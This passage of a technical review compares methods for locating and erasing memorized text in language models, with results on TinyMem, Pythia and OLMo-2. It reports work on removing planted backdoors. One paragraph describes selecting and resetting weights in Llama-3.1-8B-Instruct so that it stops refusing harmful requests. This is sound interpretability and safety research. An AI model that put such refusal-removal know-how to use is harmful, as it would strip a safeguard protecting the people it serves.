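A gradient is also a poor guide to the effect of setting a weight to zero. To a first approximation, zeroing a weight $w$ with gradient $g$ changes the loss by $-wg$. Zeroing a weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 10 changes the loss by 0.01, while zeroing a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −1 raises it by 0.5. Durable ranks the first weight higher. It also discards the gradient's sign by taking the absolute value, so it may remove weights that were making the memorized text less likely. Such weights seem to exist, since *Controllable Memorization in LLMs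 via Weight Pruning* (2025) reports that pruning can raise exact extraction by up to 40.9 percent as well as lower it.

Greedy, the one older method of the six, removes one weight at a time. It computes gradients on a mixture of memorized and other sequences, counting the memorized ones negatively, and removes the weight with the largest absolute gradient. Then it recomputes the gradients and repeats. Recomputing accounts for the weights already removed, but it is slow. Removing about 69,000 weights from Pythia-6.9B, or 0.001 percent, took ten hours. Using the absolute value also causes a problem, because a weight that matters only for ordinary text can have a large gradient on the mixture too.

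Second-order unlearning (SOU) uses the curvature of the loss. A model that has memorized a sequence well is near a minimum of the loss on that sequence, where gradients are close to zero and say little. If the loss is a parabola with curvature $c$ around the current value of a weight, moving the weight from $w$ to zero raises the loss by $\tfrac12 c w^2$. For many interacting weights, the score becomes

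$$s_i = \frac{w_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures. Researchers who want to shrink a network use such scores to find the weights that matter least. SOU removes those that matter most for the memorized sequences. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of weights, which ruled it out for Pythia.

Subnet trains a mask that switches each weight on or off. Each weight starts with a random score. At every training step, the method switches off the weights with the highest absolute scores, runs the model on the memorized sequences, and adjusts the scores. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the switch as if it passed the score through unchanged. Unlike Hard Concrete and Slimming, Subnet searches with the selected weights off, as they are in the final test.

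BalancedSubnet adds ordinary text to this training. It looks for the mask $m$ that minimizes

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{other}}(m) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{mem}}(m)$$

where $\ell_{\text{other}}$ and $\ell_{\text{mem}}$ are the losses on ordinary and memorized text, and the number of weights to switch off is fixed in advance. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance, and the researchers tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The minus sign means that training raises the loss on memorized text while keeping the other loss low.

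Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7. Removing weight A raises the loss on memorized text by 2 and the loss on other text by 0.1. Removing weight B raises them by 3 and 1.5. Subnet would remove B before A, because removing B raises the loss on memorized text more. BalancedSubnet removes A and keeps B, because removing A changes its objective by $0.7(0.1) - 0.3(2) = -0.53$, an improvement, while removing B changes it by $0.7(1.5) - 0.3(3) = +0.15$.

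The paper's descriptions of these two masks conflict with its pseudocode. According to the text, Subnet maximizes the loss on memorized sequences, but its pseudocode shows an ordinary training step, which would lower that loss. The step lacks the minus sign used in the pseudocode for BalancedSubnet. The results fit the text better, since a mask that protected the memorized sequences would be unlikely to cut their reproduction to 3 percent, as Subnet did on Pythia-6.9B.

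The pseudocode and the text also conflict on where the methods compare weights. The pseudocode removes the top weights layer by layer, but the text describes both methods as ranking weights across the whole model and gives this as one reason for BalancedSubnet's success. The results don't show which version the researchers ran, so this reason is doubtful.

### Results on TinyMem

The table shows results for the four-layer models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of altered sequences that the model still produces. The second is accuracy on ordinary sequences for the number model (higher is better) and perplexity for the language model (lower is better).

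| Method | Selects | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Language, noise | Language, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 34.7 / 97.0 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 13.1 / 56.9 | 100 / 63.2 |
| Hard Concrete | Neurons | 9.1 / 94.7 | 0.2 / 96.9 | 0 / 69.9 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Slimming | Neurons | 3.0 / 90.3 | 25.3 / 96.0 | 0 / 62.1 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Activations | Neurons | 0 / 87.4 | 0 / 96.4 | 0 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.2 |
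| Integrated gradients | Neurons | 0.6 / 87.7 | 0 / 95.5 | 0 / 64.5 | 100 / 63.1 |
| Zero-Out | Neurons | 29.3 / 92.9 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 0 / 57.3 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Greedy | Weights | 6.0 / 95.9 | 98.6 / 96.7 | 0 / 70.9 | 95.1 / 105.2 |
| SOU | Weights | 0.8 / 87.0 | 49.1 / 76.1 | 1.3 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.1 |
| Durable | Weights | 0.8 / 94.3 | 28.0 / 85.8 | 0.2 / 58.8 | 93.5 / 190.0 |
| Durable-agg | Weights | 1.0 / 94.3 | 24.7 / 86.2 | 0.4 / 71.5 | 100 / 612.5 |
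| Subnet | Weights | 0.8 / 92.8 | 1.1 / 61.6 | 0 / 60.4 | 96.8 / 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 0.1 / 96.1 | 0 / 96.8 | 0 / 57.2 | 0 / 71.9 |

BalancedSubnet, which chooses single weights, is the only method that removes nearly all memorized content in all four settings. But in two of them, a neuron method does about as well. Zero-Out removes all the noise from the language model at practically the same perplexity, and Hard Concrete removes nearly all of the backdoor from the number model at practically the same accuracy.

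Only one of the six weight methods, BalancedSubnet, removes the language backdoor. It reduces the backdoor to zero but raises perplexity by 14 percent, from 63.15 to 71.86. The best of the other five weight methods, Durable, leaves the backdoor at 93.5 percent and triples the perplexity. All five neuron methods leave it at 100 percent.

The neuron results in this column come from ablations so mild that perplexity hardly moved. For each method, the researchers tried several settings and reported the one with the lowest sum of two percentage changes, in memorization and in perplexity. They added a penalty of 100 points if memorization had not changed at all. Under this rule, a setting that erased the backdoor would have won unless it more than tripled the perplexity. So stronger ablation apparently didn't help, at least not without wrecking the model. (Slimming and Zero-Out have identical entries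 in this column, down to a running time of 58.24 seconds, so one of them may be a copying error.)

Zhang and colleagues also used TinyMem and report the same 100 percent on the language backdoor for Hard Concrete, Slimming, Activations, Zero-Out and Greedy. They observed no reproduction in any of the settings with their own method, which intervenes while the model runs.

Plain retraining is a useful standard for all of these methods. When Sakarvadia and colleagues trained the language model for five more passes on its unaltered data, the noise disappeared and perplexity fell to 51.7. The same retraining removed the backdoor, with a perplexity of 57.6. Both results beat BalancedSubnet without locating anything. But retraining took about an hour, while BalancedSubnet took a minute and a half on noise and 15 minutes on the backdoor.

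### Results on Pythia

For the Pythia models, the researchers left out integrated gradients, Zero-Out and SOU because they required too much computation. A DEL sequence counted as memorized only if the model reproduced the first 40 suffix tokens exactly.

The table below compares methods by the score the paper used to choose settings. The score is the percentage change in memorization plus the percentage change in perplexity, so lower is better. For example, BalancedSubnet reduced memorization in Pythia-6.9B by 93 percent and raised perplexity by 17 percent, for a score of −76.

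| Method | Selects | 2.8B: memorized / perplexity | Score | 6.9B: memorized / perplexity | Score | Time on 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 53.47% / 21.98 | 0 | 89.31% / 19.46 | 0 | – |
| Hard Concrete | Neurons | 8.71% / 31.75 | −39 | 13.66% / 26.98 | −46 | 58 seconds |
| Slimming | Neurons | 31.88% / 23.22 | −35 | 58.02% / 20.14 | −32 | 6 seconds |
| Activations | Neurons | 8.91% / 27.90 | −56 | 7.13% / 25.53 | −61 | 21 seconds |
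| Greedy | Weights | 4.36% / 32.35 | −45 | 1.39% / 34.57 | −21 | 10 hours |
| Durable | Weights | 6.93% / 35.49 | −26 | 6.14% / 33.06 | −23 | 10 seconds |
| Durable-agg | Weights | 4.95% / 48.00 | +28 | 4.55% / 38.69 | +4 | 7 minutes |
| Subnet | Weights | 9.90% / 30.08 | −45 | 3.17% / 29.41 | −45 | 7 minutes |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 9.11% / 23.02 | −78 | 6.53% / 22.73 | −76 | 4 minutes |

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that weight methods reduce memorization better than neuron methods. Judged on memorization alone, this holds on Pythia-6.9B, where the five weight methods leave an average of 4.4 percent of the sequences memorized and the three neuron methods leave 26.3 percent. But the weight methods also damage the model more, with an average perplexity of 31.7 compared with 24.2 for the neuron methods.

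When memorization and perplexity are combined into one score, BalancedSubnet is clearly first on both models. Activations, a neuron method that needs no training and finishes in 21 seconds, is second. It also ranks above Hard Concrete, which beat it in DEL. The score is crude because it treats a doubling of perplexity as exactly cancelling the removal of all memorized text. But Activations leaves fewer sequences memorized than Subnet on Pythia-2.8B and has lower perplexity than Subnet on both models, so its high rank doesn't depend entirely on how the score weighs the two measures.

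The researchers repeated the removal at four points in Pythia's training, from step 36,000 to the final step, 143,000, and each method's results changed little between them.

### Weights, or a better objective?

BalancedSubnet differs from the neuron methods in several ways besides selecting single weights. It uses ordinary text during selection, so it can avoid weights that are important for processing such text. None of the five neuron methods can do this.

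BalancedSubnet trains the same kind of mask over weights as Subnet but adds ordinary text to the objective, which prevents most of the increase in perplexity. On Pythia-2.8B, Subnet raises perplexity by 8.1 and BalancedSubnet by 1.0, although both remove about the same amount of memorized text. On Pythia-6.9B, the increases are 10.0 and 3.3, but BalancedSubnet also leaves about twice as many sequences memorized.

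The comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of the unit is between Subnet, which chooses single weights, and Hard Concrete, which chooses whole neurons. Both learn their masks from memorized text alone. They perform nearly equally on Pythia-2.8B, where Subnet leaves 9.9 percent memorized at a perplexity of 30.1 and Hard Concrete leaves 8.7 percent at 31.8. On Pythia-6.9B, Subnet removes more memorized text but does more damage. Neither result suggests a large advantage for single weights, although the comparison should favour Subnet somewhat because its training objective matches the removal test.

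Including ordinary text isn't enough on its own. Greedy uses both kinds of text but has the second-highest perplexity on Pythia-6.9B, perhaps because of its absolute-value score. The researchers could also test only one setting for Greedy. They tried 72 combinations of settings for BalancedSubnet, 24 for Subnet, 18 each for Hard Concrete and Slimming, and 5 for Activations, and reported the best for each method. More attempts give a method a better chance of a good result, but this is unlikely to explain a lead as large as BalancedSubnet's.

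Training a mask over neurons with BalancedSubnet's objective would help show whether BalancedSubnet's advantage comes from that objective or from choosing single weights. If the neuron mask performed as well as BalancedSubnet, the objective would explain the advantage. Sakarvadia and colleagues did not test such a method, so their experiments don't establish that choosing weights works better than choosing neurons.

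### How large can a location be?

Another reason for doubt is that the methods remove very different shares of the model. On Pythia, most of the weight methods removed less than 0.01 percent of the weights, but Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed about 2 to 10 percent, or roughly 140 to 690 million weights in Pythia-6.9B.

Most neuron methods ablated 4 to 6 percent of the neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, these neurons have 170 to 260 million attached weights, or 2.5 to 3.8 percent of the model. The most successful weight method therefore removes about as much of the model as the neuron methods do, or more, though it may choose what to remove more selectively.

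BalancedSubnet also switches off a very large number of weights relative to the amount of text it removes. Pythia-6.9B reproduced 451 of the 505 sequences in its set before the method was applied and 33 afterwards. The 418 lost suffixes contain about 17,000 tokens, so BalancedSubnet switched off at least 8,000 weights for every token.

Many of the weights that BalancedSubnet switches off may have nothing to do with the memorized text. The method has to switch off a fixed number of weights, so once it has found the ones that matter, it can make up the number with weights that aren't needed for either memorized or other text. Large models have many such weights. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspect that both Subnet and BalancedSubnet remove more when a model has more capacity than its task requires, which fits this explanation. Switching the removed weights back on in groups would show how many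 of them the effect depends on.

A small selection can also be imprecise. Greedy removes about 69,000 weights, or 0.001 percent of Pythia-6.9B, and raises perplexity by 78 percent, so some of those weights must be important for text in general. For a set of weights to count as a location, removing it should affect the memorized text and leave other text mostly unchanged. By that standard, the hundreds of millions of weights that BalancedSubnet selects are a better candidate than Greedy's much smaller set.

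A large body of memorized text might also reasonably take up several percent of a model, since Boglioni and colleagues needed about that much to store their invented personal data. Several percent would be far too much for one passage, judging by the single sentences planted in INJ.

Example-tied dropout tries to control where memorized data is stored during training. It reserves a few weights for each training example, then discards them at the end. In TinyMem's number model, this removed all the memorized noise but reduced accuracy from 97 to 42 percent. In the language model, perplexity became infinite.

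At best, BalancedSubnet finds a region that matters for the 505 sequences as a group, but it doesn't show where any one of them is. To test whether it can locate a single sequence, one could train the mask on that sequence and add the other memorized sequences to the text that the mask has to preserve. The method would then use DEL's negative sequences when selecting weights.

### Memorized text that the mask never saw

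If BalancedSubnet finds weights specific to the sequences it trained on, removing those weights should leave other memorized sequences intact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* on OLMo-2, a family of open models with public training data. They collected 1,000 passages that the 7B model had memorized from its training corpus, Dolma, each with a 64-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. They trained the mask on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on 512 memorized historical quotes, none of them used in training the mask, where the model had to produce the last 8 tokens. They repeated the experiment on the 1B model with smaller sets of passages.

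| Model | Unseen Dolma passages reproduced | Historical quotes reproduced | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 99.9% → 6.0% | 99.9% → 60.0% | 19.04 → 23.59 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 98.5% → 3.0% | 98.5% → 57.0% | 23.19 → 25.41 |

Nearly all the unseen Dolma passages disappeared along with the others, so the mask had evidently captured something that memorized web text has in common. Merullo and colleagues had already removed near-duplicates, and the examples they print include lists of HTML tags, "save for later" buttons and postal addresses. The result is a success for someone who wants a model to stop reproducing its training data in general, but it fails as localization of particular passages because DEL would count each of those unseen passages as collateral damage.

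The model still reproduced 60 percent of the quotes, compared with 6 percent of the Dolma passages. Part of this gap comes from suffix length, since 8 tokens are much easier to get right than 48. If the model had the same independent chance of getting each token right, 60 percent success over 8 tokens would mean only $0.6^6 \approx 4.7$ percent over 48, slightly less than the Dolma result. But the errors on the Dolma passages came much earlier than this calculation implies. In a separate check, the model's output matched the true suffix for only 4.6 tokens on average, even counting the passages it still reproduced in full. The quotes were therefore more resistant, though by less than a direct comparison of the two percentages would imply.

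Merullo and colleagues' own method, which edits the weights without training on a list of memorized passages, reduced the quotes to 16.1 percent at a slightly lower perplexity of 22.84. The quotes therefore survived BalancedSubnet because of a weakness in its mask, not because of a general limit on editing weights. In Merullo and colleagues' run on the 7B model, BalancedSubnet also used a much smaller mask than on Pythia, with a sparsity setting of 0.15 percent. Removing several percent of the weights is evidently not always necessary, although the models and texts differ too much for a direct comparison.

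The edited model often produced nonsense. When prompted with the beginning of a memorized passage, it often repeated the word "measure". The objective rewards this because the loss on memorized text has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the objective by making the true tokens less probable, long after the model has stopped reproducing the passage. Some harmless prompts had the same effect. The model completed "The opposite of up is" with "down" and then began repeating "measure". It still continued the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and the preamble to the US Constitution as it had before editing.

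The damage to other abilities was uneven. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 66.4 percent on a test of sports knowledge and from 77.2 to 58.8 percent on a test of adjective order, but by only 1.4 points on a trivia test. The comparison on Pythia measured damage only by perplexity, which can't reveal losses concentrated in a few abilities.

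## Why do the methods disagree?

The learned masks, Slimming and Hard Concrete, find more of the planted neurons in INJ and erase more of the target in DEL than the other methods do. They also do the most damage to other sequences on the Pythia models. In later tests by Sakarvadia and colleagues, the much simpler Activations method outperformed them.

Chang and colleagues conclude that INJ and DEL rank the five methods in the same order. The three models that both benchmarks cover allow 26 comparisons between two methods on the same model. With 0.1 percent of neurons planted in INJ and 0.5 percent selected in both tests, the same method wins in INJ and the target half of DEL in 22 of the 26 comparisons. All four exceptions involve Activations. On damage to negative sequences, the order almost reverses, and only one of the 26 comparisons agrees with INJ.

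The table gives the rankings on Pythia-6.9B. The last column uses a combined score for memorization and perplexity to rank the three neuron methods that Sakarvadia and colleagues ran on this model.

| Method | INJ, 0.1% planted, 0.5% selected | INJ, 1% planted, 1% selected | DEL, target lost | DEL, negatives kept | Removal of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
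| Slimming | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Activations | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | not run |

The reversal on negatives is partly an artefact of ablating the same number of neurons for every method. The changes in the lower half of the ranking are harder to dismiss. Activations has higher recall than integrated gradients in the first column (59.5 versus 39.6 percent) but lower recall in the second (7.9 versus 12.8 percent), although both columns use the same model, sentences and methods.

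Activations' lead in the last column is clear on Pythia-6.9B, where it leaves fewer sequences memorized than Hard Concrete and has lower perplexity. On Pythia-2.8B, the two methods leave nearly the same share memorized (8.9 percent for Activations and 8.7 percent for Hard Concrete), and Activations is ahead only on perplexity.

### Two neurons that do the same job

A small example shows how the scoring rules can disagree even when everything about the model is known. Suppose that a model's support for a memorized token is

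$$y = \min(1,\; h_1 + h_2), \qquad h_1 = h_2 = 1$$

Either neuron alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1. A third neuron in the same layer has an activation of 5 but no effect on this token. The three neurons' output vectors all have length 1.

When Zero-Out removes neuron 1, the output is still $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, so the neuron's score is zero. Neuron 2 scores zero for the same reason, and neuron 3 scores zero because it is irrelevant. The gradient at the actual activations is also zero for all three, because $h_1 + h_2 = 2$ and the output is flat when this sum is above 1.

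Activations gives the neurons scores of 1, 1 and 5, so the irrelevant neuron comes first.

Integrated gradients scales the whole layer up from zero, so the output along the path is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each of the first two neurons is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each gets a score of 0.5. The third neuron gets a score of 0.

The result for Slimming depends on where training starts. Let the loss be $1 - y$ and the penalty 0.1 times the sum of the mask values. Any mask with $m_1 + m_2 = 1$ and $m_3 = 0$ is optimal, including (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). But every mask value starts at 1, and the first two always have equal gradients, so they shrink together and end at 0.5 each.

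Hard Concrete charges for each open neuron. If every random draw turns a neuron fully on or off, and $p_i$ is the probability that neuron $i$ is on, training minimizes

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2) + 0.1\,(p_1 + p_2 + p_3)$$

The loss is 0.10 when the mask keeps one useful neuron on and turns the other two neurons off. It is 0.20 when both useful neurons stay on, and 0.19 when each is on 90 percent of the time. The best mask therefore keeps one useful neuron and discards the other. Ablating the kept neuron leaves the output at 1 because the discarded one is back on during the test.

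When either of two neurons can produce the memorized output alone, switching off one has no effect, so a mask trained to destroy the output must switch off both. Subnet trains a weight mask for erasure in this way. If it started from the intact model, the gradient for each neuron would be zero. But Subnet starts with random scores and some weights already off. If one of the two neurons happens to be off, turning down the other lowers the output, so the gradient for that neuron is no longer zero and training can find it.

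| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output after ablating the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on how ties are broken |
| Activations | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slimming | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard Concrete | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 | 0 or 1, depending on which neuron comes second |
| Mask trained to erase | off | off | on | 0 |

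Exact twins in the same layer are probably not the main pattern in memorized sequences. If they were, Hard Concrete should do badly in DEL, but it erases more of the target than any other method on both Pythia models.

The outcome changes if the twins are in different layers. Integrated gradients scales only one layer at a time, so the output along the path is $\min(1, \alpha + 1)$, which is always 1, and both neurons get a score of zero. The masks cover all layers at once, so Slimming still gives 0.5 to each neuron and Hard Concrete still finds one of the two. The masks therefore find at least one neuron while integrated gradients and Zero-Out find neither, which is closer to what the benchmarks show.

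### Scoring neurons alone or together

Chang and colleagues say the masks lead because they learn to switch off many neurons at once, while the other methods consider each neuron individually. That describes Zero-Out exactly but integrated gradients less accurately, since integrated gradients takes into account the other neurons in the same layer, though not those in other layers.

DEL gives some direct support for this explanation. If the effects of single removals added up, removing the neurons that Zero-Out selects would raise the loss more than removing any other set with the same number of neurons per layer. On GPT2-XL, removing them lowers accuracy by 46.1 points, while removing Slimming's selection lowers it by 57.8. Accuracy isn't the same as loss, so the test is imperfect, but the gap is large. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing one neuron doesn't reliably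 predict the effect of removing many.

The idea that layers back each other up is an inference, but it fits some of the INJ results, because the planted neurons are scattered over all layers. At the wider selection, integrated gradients finds 84.8 percent of them in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, but only 30 to 40 percent in the three models with 32 or 48 layers. Those models also differ in size, training data and number of planted neurons, so depth may not be the reason. Running integrated gradients with all layers scaled up together would test the idea, since recall on the larger models should rise if backup between layers is the problem.

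### From gradients to a learned mask

Arora and colleagues found a mathematical link between gradient scores and learned masks. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, trains a mask without a sparsity penalty. Each component has a score $s_i$, initially zero. At every training step, the method draws a random number $k$ of components to keep and computes the mask

$$\alpha_i = \operatorname{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

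where the constant $c_k$ makes the mask values add up to $k$. It then runs the model on a prompt, mixing each component's normal value with its value on an altered prompt in the proportions $\alpha_i$ and $1 - \alpha_i$. The gradient shows which scores to raise so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ changes from step to step, training produces a single ranking for selections of every size. The name refers to nested Russian dolls, since each smaller selection sits inside the next larger one.

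In the first step all the scores are equal, so every component has the same mask value, $t = k/N$ for $N$ components. Let $g_i(t)$ be the rate at which the objective improves as component $i$ is turned up from that state. Averaged over the random choice of $k$, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives the scores

$$s_i \approx \frac{\eta}{6}\left(G_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j G_j\right), \qquad G_i = \int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,g_i(t)\,dt$$

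$G_i$ is a form of integrated gradients that gives most weight to the middle of the path. Subtracting the average shifts all scores equally, so their order doesn't change. For the twin neurons above, $g_i(t)$ is 1 up to $t = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so $G_i$ is 0.5 for each, the same as with ordinary integrated gradients, although the formula is only approximate for so few components. The path increases all components together, so the twins would get 0.5 each even if they were in different layers.

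A gradient score of this kind is thus a learned mask after one training step. Later steps start from unequal scores, so their gradients are computed with the highly ranked components mostly on and the others mostly off. This link depends on the training algorithm. Adam, a common optimizer, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so its first step can keep only the signs of the gradients.

Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka Attribution on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public 2025 benchmark of methods for finding the model components that carry out a task. The method leads the leaderboard with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark includes tasks such as naming the person who receives something in a sentence, simple arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions, but no memorization tasks.

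The leaderboard score measures how well the model keeps its preference for the right answer when only the selected components work normally, averaged over selections of many sizes. A random ranking gets about 0.25. Scores can go far above 1 because removing components that lower the right answer's score may make the model prefer that answer more strongly than the intact model does. Arora and colleagues therefore also report compactness, which counts how often the model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small selections.

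The leading entry ranks connections between components. The table below gives averages from separate validation runs that ranked whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

| Method | Leaderboard measure | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution without learning | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Mask with Hard Concrete draws | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

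With learning switched off, Matryoshka Attribution scores about the same as integrated gradients, as expected from the mathematics. Learning raises the leaderboard measure from 1.33 to 2.06 with the same number of gradient computations. This is the best evidence that training components jointly can improve a ranking, but it applies only to that measure. On compactness, learning makes almost no difference, and the mask with Hard Concrete draws does much worse than integrated gradients. So the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of a learned mask and a gradient method on these tasks too.

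Learning helped more in an experiment on single rows of weight matrices. Arora and colleagues looked for the weights that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, and reset 1 percent of its parameters to their values from before it was trained to follow instructions. When Matryoshka Attribution selected the weights, the model's score on a test of harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score for following instructions fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. A gradient method with the same objective raised harmful compliance to 59.5 and lowered instruction following to 47.5. Refusal appears across many prompts, so the result may not carry over to a single memorized passage.

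Arora and colleagues also compared the methods' rankings. The gradient methods that performed poorly ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did and differed from it mainly on feed-forward blocks. Stronger methods, including the other masks, gave rankings similar to Matryoshka Attribution's. INJ and DEL search only feed-forward layers, so these benchmarks may be testing the methods where the rankings differ most. But a feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, and methods that agree about blocks may still disagree about the neurons inside them.

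### Enough to keep and enough to erase

Slimming and Hard Concrete look for neurons that are sufficient to reproduce a sequence, while DEL tests whether those neurons are necessary. In the twins example, neuron 1 is sufficient but not necessary, while the pair is both. If ten neurons could each supply the token, the smallest sufficient set would have one neuron, but erasing the token would require removing all ten.

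The leaderboard score measures whether the selected components are sufficient, because it keeps them and replaces the others. A method could therefore rank first on the leaderboard and do poorly in DEL even if both tests are sound.

Arora and colleagues also tried two simple methods that test one component at a time. One replaces a single component's value in an otherwise normal run, which measures whether the model needs it. The other restores a single component in a run where everything else has its value from the altered prompt, which measures whether it is enough by itself. On the test tasks, the replacement method trailed Matryoshka Attribution by 0.92 on average, and the restoration method trailed it by 1.78, about the same as a random ranking (1.79). A component that is useful in combination may have no effect alone, so restoring components one at a time gives almost no information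 about which group to keep.

This shows that the two questions can produce very different rankings, at least for single components. There is less evidence that the difference matters for memorized sequences. The closest comparison is between Hard Concrete and Subnet. Only Subnet trains for erasure, and neither method is clearly better on Pythia. They also differ in whether they select neurons or weights, which could hide an effect. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Sakarvadia and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment, which would train the same neuron mask twice, once to keep a sequence and once to erase it, and test both versions on DEL.

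### A theorem about gradient scores

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt integrated gradients. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any attribution method that is both complete and linear, as integrated gradients is, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the example and its average output on a baseline:

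$$\sum_j A(j) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

With a single baseline point $x'$, the last term is $f(x')$. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players.

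Two models with one input each show the problem. Let the input be 1 for the example and 0 for the baseline. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising beyond that. Model B's output climbs to 2 at the halfway point, falls back to 1 at the example and keeps falling. A complete method must give the input a score of $1 - 0 = 1$ in both models. But a slight increase in the input from 1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's, so no one can tell from the score which will happen. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because each input's function can be changed separately.

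Suppose someone tries to tell the two models apart using only the score, and answers "B" with probability $q$. The score is the same for both models, so the answer is right with probability $q$ when the model is B and $1 - q$ when it is A. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours near the example if the class of possible models is rich enough. Reasonably sized neural networks usually meet this condition, but linear models don't.

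The theorem has two limits when applied to memorized sequences. First, it describes the worst case over all models in a class, whereas INJ and DEL use a few particular models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both for randomly drawn polynomials and on eight real datasets of images and tables. Second, the theorem is about input features, so applying it to neurons means treating one layer's activations as the inputs and the rest of the network as the model.

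The theorem's most important limit here is that it concerns only changes near the example and requires the baseline to lie outside that neighbourhood. Ablation sets a neuron to zero, which is the baseline Chang and colleagues use, so the theorem does not cover it. In the model with one input, completeness still gives the exact effect of ablation, because the score is the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Completeness does not guarantee this with several neurons. Each of the twins, for example, has a score of 0.5, but removing either one does not change the output.

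The theorem therefore doesn't explain why integrated gradients erases less of the target than the masks do. It is a better argument against using the scores to predict the effect of slightly raising or lowering a neuron's activation.

Arora and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover Matryoshka Attribution. Adding the same number to all its scores leaves the mask unchanged, so their sum has no fixed meaning and the method isn't complete. It isn't linear either, because a component ranked alone has nothing to be compared with and keeps its initial score of zero. This doesn't guarantee that the method is accurate, but the method does follow Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the task concretely and then test or optimize for it directly.

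### Ranking within layers or across the model

Methods that perform about equally under one rule for selecting neurons from their scores can perform very differently under another. With 0.1 percent of GPT2-XL's neurons planted and 0.5 percent selected layer by layer, Zero-Out finds 31.9 percent of the planted neurons, Activations 30.6 percent and integrated gradients 29.7 percent. When Chang and colleagues used the same scores to rank all the model's neurons together, Zero-Out still found 31.1 percent, but Activations fell to 6.7 percent and integrated gradients to 6.0 percent.

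All the methods favour the bottom layers, and completeness may explain why the effect is so strong for integrated gradients. A layer's scores add up to the probability that the model would lose without that layer's neurons. Losing the bottom layer probably damages almost any prediction, so its scores would add up to a large total whether or not its neurons have anything to do with the planted sentence. Zero-Out removes only one neuron at a time, so the importance of the whole layer doesn't inflate its scores in the same way. This explanation is an inference, unlike the effect of the ranking rule, which was shown by experiment.

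Durable and Durable-agg, two of the weight methods that Sakarvadia and colleagues tested, also differ in this ranking rule. They argue that ranking across the whole model, as Durable-agg does, is better because it can compare weights in different layers. But on both Pythia models, Durable-agg removed only slightly more memorized text than Durable and raised perplexity considerably more. They chose the number of weights separately for each method, so the ranking rule may not be the only cause of these differences.

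### One sequence or five hundred

Activations may do well in the last column of the rankings because Sakarvadia and colleagues removed all the memorized sequences together. Activations then averages over the whole set, so it favours neurons that are active on many of the sequences. Neurons shared by many sequences are poor choices in DEL but good ones when all the sequences are removed at once. No experiment has isolated this effect by running the same methods on one sequence and on many with everything else unchanged.

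The measure of success also changed, from the share of correct tokens to exact reproduction of 40 tokens. If an ablation gave each token an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, token accuracy would still be 95 percent, but only $0.95^{40} \approx 13$ percent of sequences would be reproduced exactly. Weak and strong erasure can therefore look almost the same when only exact reproduction counts. In DEL, Hard Concrete removes about twice as many of the target's tokens as Activations on Pythia-6.9B, but that advantage would then make little difference to the score.

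The tests also used different settings. DEL ablates the same share of neurons for every method, while Sakarvadia and colleagues chose the best share for each. For Hard Concrete, they varied only this share and the number of training passes (1, 10 or 20). Chang and colleagues had also tuned its other settings, such as the learning rate. Hard Concrete may therefore have done worse in the later test partly because its other settings were less suitable for a large set of sequences.

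The twin neurons show why the number of training passes could matter. Both start with the same chance of being on, and training first moves both towards 90 percent. Small random differences later push one up and the other down. If training stops early, both neurons have high scores, and ablating the top two erases the token. With longer training, the mask fits its objective better but drops one of the two neurons that must be ablated to erase the token. Whether this happens in real models is unknown.

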